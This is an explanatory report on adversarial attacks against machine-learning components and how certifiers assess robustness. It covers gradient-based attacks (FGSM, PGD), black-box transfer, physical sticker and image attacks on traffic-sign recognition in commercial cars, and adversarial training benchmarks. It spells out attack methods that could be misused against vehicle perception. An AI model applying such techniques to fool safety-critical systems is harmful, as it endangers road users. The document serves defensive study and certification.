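# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning components in AI certification

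## Adversarial inputs, AI components and what certification checks

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is an attempt to make a trained model give a wrong or unwanted output by giving it an input chosen or altered for that purpose, called an adversarial input or adversarial example. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), researchers demonstrated such attacks on simple spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial inputs for neural networks, the type of model behind most image recognition.

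Certification is a formal finding, usually by an independent body, that a product meets stated requirements. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) applies to AI, defines it as third-party attestation. Certifiers have long experience with machinery and conventional software, but machine learning complicates their work because a model can do well on every ordinary test and still fail on an input built by an attacker. A certifier who finds such a weakness has to decide whether it is a defect in the model or a threat that the surrounding system should contain.

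### The model and what surrounds it

The software in a car that detects pedestrians with a camera receives each image as a long list of numbers, x, which record the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The model is a function f that turns x into an output f(x; θ), such as a set of boxes drawn on the image, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. The parameters θ are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Engineers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. A training procedure then adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures the gap between the model's outputs and the marked answers. Running the trained model on new inputs is called inference.

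Software built this way cannot be tested in the usual way. Cremers, Englander and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, that engineers cannot break a learned model into units and verify each one separately. In general, they also cannot write a formula for the inputs on which the model is reliable. Developers instead measure performance on images kept back from training, which should have the same statistical distribution as the training images. The result is an average over typical images, but an attacker has no reason to use typical images and can search for ones on which the model fails.

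The white paper also separated the model from its surroundings, and Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the audit catalogue that grew out of it, set out the terms in detail:

- **AI component:** the trained model together with its own pre-processing and post-processing. In the car this could mean the code that rescales the camera image, the neural network, and the code that discards boxes with low scores.
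- **Embedding:** the ordinary software, sensors and monitors around the AI component that feed it, check it and act on its outputs. A module that compares each detection with the previous frames belongs here. (The word has nothing to do with the numerical vectors that machine-learning engineers also call embeddings.)
- **AI application:** the component and its embedding, working together in a stated context of use. Here that is pedestrian detection in a car on the road.

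Poretschkin and colleagues count the software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency as part of the AI application, but not the software that plans the car's route. Where an assessor sets these boundaries affects whether an adversarial attack counts as causing a failure. A component that misses a pedestrian in one frame has failed, but the application may not have if a tracking module or a second sensor supplies the missing detection.

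### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is chosen for its effect on the model, unlike noise such as rain on the lens or grain in a dark image, which also causes errors. A detector may tolerate a lot of random grain and still fail on a much smaller change that an attacker has computed.

Unfamiliar data poses a different problem from adversarial inputs. If a detector trained on city streets is shown an underwater scene, the input is outside its domain and nobody expects a correct answer. The sensible response is to recognise the input as foreign and intercept it. An adversarial input, by contrast, typically looks ordinary, and the right answer remains obvious to a human observer. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore group noise and adversarial examples together, as disturbances that the component ought to process correctly, and treat unfamiliar data separately.

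A conventional software exploit takes advantage of a mistake in the code, such as a missing check on the length of a message. Programmers can find and patch the mistake. During an adversarial attack, however, the code may run exactly as written. The weakness is in the function the model learned, so there is no single line of code to correct. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, though a real attacker can combine platform attacks with adversarial ones.

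Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the change to the input must be small. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), requires a "small perturbation", which fits the research literature better than practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed 4,600 samples to human analysts because it could not classify them with confidence. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. A definition based on the attacker's purpose covers these cases, and a certifier probably needs this wider definition.

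### Where these attacks sit among others

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2, that classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's aim. During training, the attacker may corrupt the data or the model. After deployment, the attacker works through the finished model's inputs and outputs. In line with the three classic categories of computer security, the attacker may aim to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results (an integrity violation), or extract information from it.

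| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Inserts or alters training examples | Integrity or availability |
| Model poisoning | Training | Alters the parameters, for example through a supplier | Integrity or availability |
| Evasion | Inference | Presents an adversarial input | Integrity |
| Confidentiality attack | Inference | Queries the model to recover training data or the model itself | Privacy |

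The categories overlap in places. A backdoor attack, for example, needs access at both training and inference. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model reacts to a hidden pattern, then later adds that pattern to an input. Some attacks at inference only slow a model down or raise its energy use. For generative AI, such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds prompt injection, in which the hostile input consists of text instructions.

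From here on, this report covers attacks that corrupt a model's output at inference, namely evasion and, for language models, prompt injection. These attacks show the certifier's problem most clearly because they happen after release. Against poisoning, a developer can at least inspect the data and control the supply chain before release. An adversarial input arrives later, often through the same channel as legitimate inputs. A car's camera, for example, has to capture whatever is on the street, including anything an attacker has put there.

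### The threat model

An assessor can assess resistance to attack only against a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate how each number in the input affects the loss. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers, but can still succeed. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the resulting inputs against the real target. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they allow a test against the worst case. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows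 the defence and designs the attack to beat it. Vassilev and colleagues want developers to test every new defence this way, since many published ones held only against weaker attacks.

What the attacker can change is usually a matter of distance. Write the altered input as x + δ, where δ is the list of changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the threat model allows, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε under a chosen measure. Three measures are common:

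- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and the altered input.
- ℓ0 is the count of numbers that the attacker has changed.

The attacker then looks for a δ within the budget that makes the model give a wrong answer. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. A common method is to choose the δ that maximises the loss L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where y is the correct answer. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

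The choice of measure is easy to overlook, but it determines which changes a budget covers. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 under ℓ∞ lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to 8, which most people would hardly notice. A black sticker on a white sign changes only a few pixels, but it falls far outside that budget because it changes them almost completely. A model that withstands every change within the budget could still fail on the sticker.

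Attacks also differ in the access they require. A digital attacker edits the pixel values after the camera has recorded them. A physical attacker doesn't need access to the car's computer, but can alter only the scene. Physical attacks are harder to build because the alteration has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change, and despite the limits of the camera.

Within a threat model, the standard measure of resistance is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters each one within the perturbation budget. If a model that classifies images by whether they show a pedestrian gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack within the budget makes 350 of those answers wrong, its measured robust accuracy is 60%. A better attack might make another 100 wrong, lowering the figure to 50% with no change in the model. Measured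 robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because it reflects only the attacks that the testers tried.

### Reliability, robustness, safety and security

Cremers and colleagues divide AI certification into six audit areas (later Fraunhofer texts call them "dimensions"): fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. Adversarial inputs are relevant to at least two of these.

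Reliability, as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework uses the term, is the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness more narrowly, as the ability of a system to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. It distinguishes adversarial robustness, against deliberate attempts to cause errors, from non-adversarial robustness, against natural changes such as blur or failing sensors. Safety means avoiding harm to people, property or the environment, and security means protecting against attacks.

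Suppose someone wears a jacket with a printed pattern that makes a car's detector overlook them, and the car does not brake. The detector failed on an input it should have handled, which is a failure of robustness and therefore of reliability. Because someone caused the failure on purpose, it is also a security breach. If the car hits a person, it is a safety failure too. All these labels can apply at once because robustness concerns the effect of a change on the output, security the intent behind it, and safety the harm that follows. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), an article on the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, makes a similar point when it describes a security threat that defeats a safety claim.

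*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, groups robustness with safety because the two share defences, and places security with privacy, although it defines security by intentional threats. Because these categories overlap, other classifications are equally defensible. Whether a successful attack shows that a component is unreliable depends on whether the "given conditions" in the definition of reliability include an attacker. If they do not, the component may still count as perfectly reliable and the attack becomes a problem for the security team, so the reliability and security teams can each reasonably assume that the other is dealing with it.

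### Tests and audits

A test yields an observation, such as the 60% above, which an auditor can use as evidence when assessing a robustness claim. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system, model or component will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions. An acceptance criterion sets what counts as good enough, for example a minimum accuracy. The auditor then judges whether the available evidence, which includes logs, monitoring data and development records as well as test results, supports the claim within a defined scope.

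In practice, the auditor starts with documents. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a process partly borrowed from financial auditing. The developer submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion and then verifies the evidence, for instance by having the developer show the computation behind a reported result.

Suppose the maker of the pedestrian detector claims that the car will detect people despite deliberate manipulation, and cites a robust accuracy of 90% under an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The figure could be correct without supporting the claim, because the budget does not cover patterns printed on clothing, the testers may not have tried an adaptive attack, and the figure describes only the detector, not the whole car. An auditor could accept a narrower claim or ask for physical trials, and could also ask for evidence that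 the rest of the car's system catches what the detector misses.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on European robustness standards, follows an existing technical report in dividing assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Statistical methods measure the drop in performance against an undisturbed reference set. Formal methods offer mathematical proof under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiment and expert judgement. Each supports a different sort of claim, so a proof about small pixel changes cannot replace a road trial.

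AI auditing does not yet reliably meet this standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published work on audits of integrated AI systems against three conditions: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard, and evaluation of the whole system. Over half of the documents did not specify the auditor, and more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal audit. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from the literature and found broad support for them among 128 practitioners, but nobody has yet evaluated how well they work in real audits.

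Even a good audit leaves some residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has applied all measures. Poretschkin and colleagues set no universal threshold for it. The assessor judges what is acceptable based on the damage a failure could do in the particular application. The residual risk from adversarial inputs is unlikely to be zero. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers can give for some of their methods, and that most defences are empirical. CEN-CENELEC likewise accepts that developers cannot eliminate every cybersecurity risk of an AI system.

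Cremers and colleagues argue that the security of the surrounding application should cover attacks that the component cannot withstand. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure both robustness and cybersecurity. Whether such divisions of responsibility work in practice depends on how components fail, what their defences achieve, and what the surrounding application can detect on its own. Each case therefore raises the question of who is responsible when the component's own defences are not enough.

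## Stickers on traffic signs: how a small change makes a component fail

Traffic-sign recognition reads road signs from a car's camera images and reports them to the driver or the driving software. Researchers have attacked it in tests ranging from single images in a laboratory to production cars, so an adversarial input can be traced from the calculation that produces it to its effect, if any, on the vehicle.

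### How an attacker computes the change

An attacker with white-box access works with the same loss that the developer used for training. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss smaller, whereas the attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as an optimisation problem. For an ℓ∞ budget, which caps the change to each pixel value, the attacker's task is to

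maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

An attacker cannot try every allowed δ. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. Even if the attacker could only raise or lower each one by a fixed amount, the number of combinations would have 925 digits.

The attacker therefore uses the gradient, written ∇ₓL, which lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Training software already computes such rates for the parameters using a procedure called backpropagation, and the same procedure can compute them for the image with little extra work.

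Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x; θ), y))

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction, +1 or −1. Every pixel value then moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Over a small enough distance, the loss is approximately linear, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL. As long as that approximation holds, no other change of at most ε per pixel value raises the loss more, because each value contributes separately to the total and has already moved as far as it can.

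Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25. A simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A safeguard that rejects low-confidence outputs would probably have let many of those errors through. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. Attacks on photographs can work with a much smaller change. The researchers changed a well-known network's classification of one image with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

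A single step relies on the straight-line approximation across the whole budget. Where the loss curves, several small steps do better, and projected gradient descent is the iterated form of the attack:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
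4. Repeat until the loss stops rising.

The update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ; θ), y))), where Π is the projection. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step of 2, a value can reach its limit after four steps. Later steps still help because the gradient changes as the image changes, and for some values the loss is higher at the opposite limit. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and takes steps that lower the loss.

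An assessor can trust projected gradient descent more if a better attack is unlikely to exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that attacks which use only gradients will rarely find inputs with a much higher loss. Projected gradient descent is therefore a sensible minimum for a robustness test, but the evidence comes from networks for small images, and they accept that isolated, more damaging inputs could exist. An auditor also needs to see the number of steps and restarts alongside the result, because a developer who stops the search early will report a higher robust accuracy for the same model.

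### Why random noise misses it

A linear score is the simplest model that shows why a computed change affects a component's output much more than noise of the same size. Suppose a component multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by a weight, adds the products, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031.

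To lower the score, the attacker reduces every value with a positive weight and increases every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.00031, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by the same 8/255, the individual contributions are as large as before, but most of them cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and the typical change (the standard deviation) is √3,072 × 0.00031, or about 0.017. The aligned change is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

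If the original image scores 0.5, the attack lowers the score to −0.46 and the component misses the sign. Noise typically leaves the score between 0.48 and 0.52, and a tester who ran a million noisy copies would probably never see it fall by more than 0.09. The attacker can bring the score to zero with less than the full budget, by shifting values a little over 4 brightness levels out of 255. Noise would have to shift each value by about 90% of the full brightness range to move the score by 0.5 in a typical trial.

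Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the aligned change moves the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of the weights. This shift grows in proportion to n, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of n, so the gap between them is wider for larger images. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor of 55 becomes 388.

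A certifier who has tested a component only with noise has evidence that it tolerates grain in a dark image, but almost none about how it behaves under attack. More noise trials won't fix this, because they sample typical changes and an attacker looks for the worst one. Training on noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. The networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits wrong, about the same as the 89.4% for the network without such training. To support a claim about attacks, the developer has to run an attack. A gradient-based attack takes so little compute that a developer who leaves it out of a test report should explain why.

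The linear example describes simple models well. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a classifier that uses a single weighted sum to separate 3s from 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The linear account is weaker for deep networks. Many of them divide the possible images into regions and behave linearly within each one, so if the account were right, an image and its attacked version should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that they fall in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above shows how many small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. The advice to the certifier holds either way, because the results for the noise-trained networks do not depend on the explanation.

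### Attacks without access to the weights

Carmakers do not publish the parameters of their sign-recognition models, so an attacker cannot compute the gradient directly. This secrecy gives limited protection because adversarial inputs often transfer, which means that an input made for one model also works on another model trained for the same task, even if the two have different designs or training data.

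*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to exploit transferability with a substitute model. The attacker trains the substitute on the target's answers, then attacks it with gradient methods. With 800 queries to each service, the researchers made commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting adversarial inputs, respectively.

One suggested reason is that the gradients of the two models tend to have the same signs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) compared the signs and found less agreement for substitutes whose adversarial inputs transferred poorly. The linear example shows how little agreement is needed. Suppose a second model also has 3,072 weights of ±0.01, but their signs match the first model's in only 60% of positions. The change computed for the first model still moves the second model's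 score by 0.19, because 60% of the contributions move it in the intended direction and 40% move it in the opposite direction. That is a fifth of the full effect, but 11 times the effect of random noise.

Attacks computed on one model do not reliably transfer to another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of inputs that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Attackers can improve their chances by computing the change against several models at once. If they can query the target, they can also search for a harmful change without gradients, which takes longer for each input but does not require training a substitute model. A certifier should therefore give little credit for secret weights, but should not assume that an attack that works on a published research model will work on the product under assessment.

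### The stop-sign experiment

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can edit pixel values directly. Someone who can only touch the sign itself has to make one change work from every viewpoint, without control of the background, and in colours that a printer can reproduce and a camera can register. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these difficulties into the optimisation. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, searches for a single δ that minimises

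λ‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + the average over i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ); θ), y*).

- **xᵢ** are many images of the sign. The researchers photographed real signs at different distances and angles and in different light, then made further variants by cropping the images, changing their brightness and transforming them geometrically.
- **M** is a mask that confines the change to chosen areas of the sign and gives it the shape of graffiti.
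- **Tᵢ** turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in image i.
- **P(δ)** is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce.
- **y\*** is the label the attacker wants, and λ sets how heavily the size of the change counts against it.

The average makes the attack suitable for the road, because a pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly. To place the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first let the change cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favours altering few pixels, and looked at where it concentrated. They then used the mask to limit the stickers to those areas and recomputed them. The formula penalises the size of the change but sets no upper limit on it, so the stickers can far exceed a small ℓ∞ budget.

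The researchers attacked two classifiers that they had built themselves. LISA-CNN recognised 17 types of US road sign, with a test accuracy of 91%. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by US ones, and had a test accuracy of 95.7%. The stationary test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the moving test, the researchers mounted a smartphone camera on a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth video frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the speed-limit label that they had chosen.

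| Classifier | Change to the stop sign | Stationary images | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Printed poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | Not reported |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Stickers resembling abstract art | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, LISA-CNN scored the stickered sign 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". The researchers also had full access to both classifiers, which they defended by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model. They cropped the sign out of each image by hand, and when they cropped more loosely, the success rate of the abstract-art stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misclassified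 the sign in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, and any misclassification of a stop sign is a road safety concern.

The experiment showed that a physical attack can make a classifier fail from many viewpoints, but it did not test a vehicle function. A production system has to find the sign in the image before classifying it, and then combine the results from many frames. If the car takes a majority vote, as Eykholt and colleagues expected, an attack that succeeds in 84.8% of frames would easily change the result. If the software instead accepts "stop" as soon as one frame shows it clearly, the same attack fails when the classifier reads even a few of the remaining frames correctly.

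### Tests on commercial vehicles

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers printed altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, even though they had no access to the target model. They describe this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The study did not establish whether other cars would behave the same way.

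*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of top-selling consumer vehicle brands. According to UC Irvine (2025), where some of the researchers work, it was the first large-scale evaluation of such systems and covered three representative attack designs. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions of certain vehicles but did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier work had suggested. Even when the average success rate is low, an attack can reliably defeat a function in one model of car, and certification of that model would have to address this however well other models did.

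One likely reason is what the researchers call spatial memorisation, a design they found to be common in commercial systems. Once such a system has recognised a sign, it keeps reporting it for that stretch of road even if later frames no longer show it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work from the moment the sign becomes readable, while one that makes a false sign appear may need to work only briefly.

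A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that the camera takes 20 usable frames on the approach, that the system remembers a sign after recognising it once, and that each frame is an independent trial. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames has to succeed in all 20, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack that works in 10% of frames has to succeed only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so the true figures would be less extreme, but memory would still make hiding harder and appearing easier. The NDSS researchers built memory into new measures of attack success and used them to re-examine existing attacks.

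Under the Fraunhofer definitions, a memory of earlier frames is part of the embedding, not the AI component. It can stop a hiding attack without making the component more robust. An auditor who looked only at the dashboard might therefore miss a serious weakness that an audit of the classifier alone would find. The component and its embedding may be hard to separate in practice, because a supplier can deliver the camera, model and memory as one sealed unit.

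UC Irvine warned in its announcement of the study that such attacks can lead to ignored road commands, unintended emergency braking and speeding. These are plausible consequences of misreading a sign, but a test of sign recognition alone cannot show whether they would happen.

A later attack took advantage of the car's memory of signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that a detector mistakes for a road sign but most people do not. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% identified the pictures as the real sign, and 41% thought they looked like something from daily life. The researchers drove two commercial vehicles past the pictures ten times in each scenario, with the picture either ahead or to the side. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit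 or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away to clear its memory, so that a sign remembered from one run would not count as a success in the next.

Memory makes weak attacks of this kind stronger. At night, the false stop sign fooled the detector only 47.8% of the time, but Ma and colleagues calculate that memory could raise the success rate to 100% for the system as a whole. Memory therefore makes cars more vulnerable to false signs even though it helps to protect them against hidden ones, so a certifier needs to ask which attack it is meant to stop before recording it as a safeguard.

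Better transfer between detectors probably explains part of the high success rate. Ma and colleagues compared their method with an older attack that fooled the detector it was designed for in 98.6% of test images, but seven other detectors in only 0.5% to 20.4%. Their own method succeeded in 42% to 100% of images across the same eight detectors. Older attacks may therefore have failed on commercial cars partly because they transferred poorly, and a certificate based on such a failure could become outdated without any change to the car.

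### From a misread sign to a driving error

A wrong entry on the dashboard is a failure of the sign-recognition function, but whether the car then runs a stop sign, or brakes for one that doesn't exist, depends on the tracking, planning and control software. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) studied this last step using three published hiding attacks, four detectors and a model of the rest of the driving system. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), it found that attacks that made the detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the vehicle. The 2026 paper concludes that researchers need closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the vehicle reacts to what it detects and its reaction changes what the camera records next.

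Distance and time account for some of these failures. In *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a more robust detector, researchers drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch on it, starting 20 metres away. The patch had no effect before frame 126 because the camera was still too far away. The paper also cites earlier evidence that a traffic violation requires the detector to fail over many frames in a row. In one of the paper's tests, a vehicle moved at 20 km/h with a camera taking 10 frames per second. The vehicle covers about 0.56 metres between frames, so a patch would have to work in about 36 consecutive frames to hide a sign over the last 20 metres.

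The range of an attack also matters when the aim is to make a car stop. Ma and colleagues put their false stop sign into a driving simulator, where the vehicle made an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Three comparison attacks produced no stops. The researchers attributed this mainly to distance, because the simulated car detected their false sign from much farther away and had time to react. In a separate physical comparison, the false sign worked at up to 30 metres, against roughly 15 for one of the older attacks. A frame-by-frame success rate would not have shown this difference unless the testers had broken it down by distance.

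A second model in the same car can reveal an attack that memory and timing do not stop. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers drove a test vehicle towards a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it, and software comparing the two outputs flagged the disagreement. However, the researchers had optimised the sign only against the detector. An attacker who knows about the comparison can try to fool both models, so an assessor would want to see the comparison tested against such an adaptive attack before counting it as protection.

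The same applies to the rest of the driving system. In the 2023 study, published attacks often had no effect on the vehicle, so the researchers built a new one, SysAdv, that takes tracking, planning and control into account. Testing a vehicle against attacks on its detector therefore gives little evidence of how it would withstand attacks designed for the whole vehicle. An attacker can also avoid stickers, which a road inspector could spot, by using infrared light on traffic signs, as Karame (2026) shows.

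An attack can fool a model without changing the vehicle's behavior, and sometimes nobody knows why. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carry adversarial patches that together make a car detect a stop sign, and they can end the attack by moving apart. In several tests the model detected a stop sign at a high rate, but the vehicle did not stop. The researchers leave the reason to future work. A certifier could record the harmless outcome, but could not say which part of the system had produced it or whether it would still occur after the next software update.

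## Adversarial training and the defences that failed on re-testing

A developer can also try to make the component resist adversarial inputs, so that the rest of the vehicle has fewer errors to catch. Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to do this, mostly for image classifiers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most of them into three groups. Some train the model to classify attacked images correctly, some add a detector that rejects suspicious images, and some try to clean the image before the model sees it.

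Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images, has held up best, although many attacks still succeed against it. Many other defences had good reported results but failed when someone attacked them with knowledge of how they worked.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed each training image as harmfully as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the same form:

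minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem, which developers approximate with projected gradient descent, and the outer part is the developer's. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues chose, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget of 8/255 per pixel value.
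3. Hold θ fixed and run ten steps of projected gradient descent, with a step size of 2/255.
4. Compute the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues use one called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the original image to a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the original and attacked versions. A weight, here 5, sets how much the penalty counts.
5. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust θ slightly to reduce that loss.

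The next batch needs a fresh attack, because images that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

The linear stop-sign detector from the previous section illustrates the effect of adversarial training. It had 3,072 weights of ±0.01, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could lower its score by 0.96. The largest possible drop is the budget ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training reduces that sum. Suppose the retrained detector uses only 300 pixel values, each with a weight of ±0.05. The sum falls from 30.72 to 15 and the largest drop to 0.47, so the detector now recognises a sign that scores 0.5 even under attack.

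Retraining has two side effects. The retrained detector ignores 2,772 pixel values that each helped a little on ordinary images, so it may make more mistakes when there is no attacker. It is also more sensitive to a small sticker. An attacker who changes only 12 pixel values, but by up to the full brightness range, could lower the original detector's score by at most 0.12 and the retrained one's by 0.6. Researchers have also found both problems in deep networks, which are far more complicated than this detector.

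### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The usual budget is 8/255 under ℓ∞. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests its entries with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

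AutoAttack has no attack settings for the developer to choose, which removes one common source of inflated results. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature, reports that AutoAttack's creators used it to re-test more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

The model that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 did comparatively well. RobustBench measured its robust accuracy at 44.04%, against zero for a model with ordinary training. The leaderboard's later entries show how the figure has risen:

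| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

As of May 2026, the 2024 model still led the benchmark's table of downloadable models. It classifies 9,368 of the 10,000 test images correctly without an attack and 7,371 under attack, so the attacker can overturn about one in five of its correct answers.

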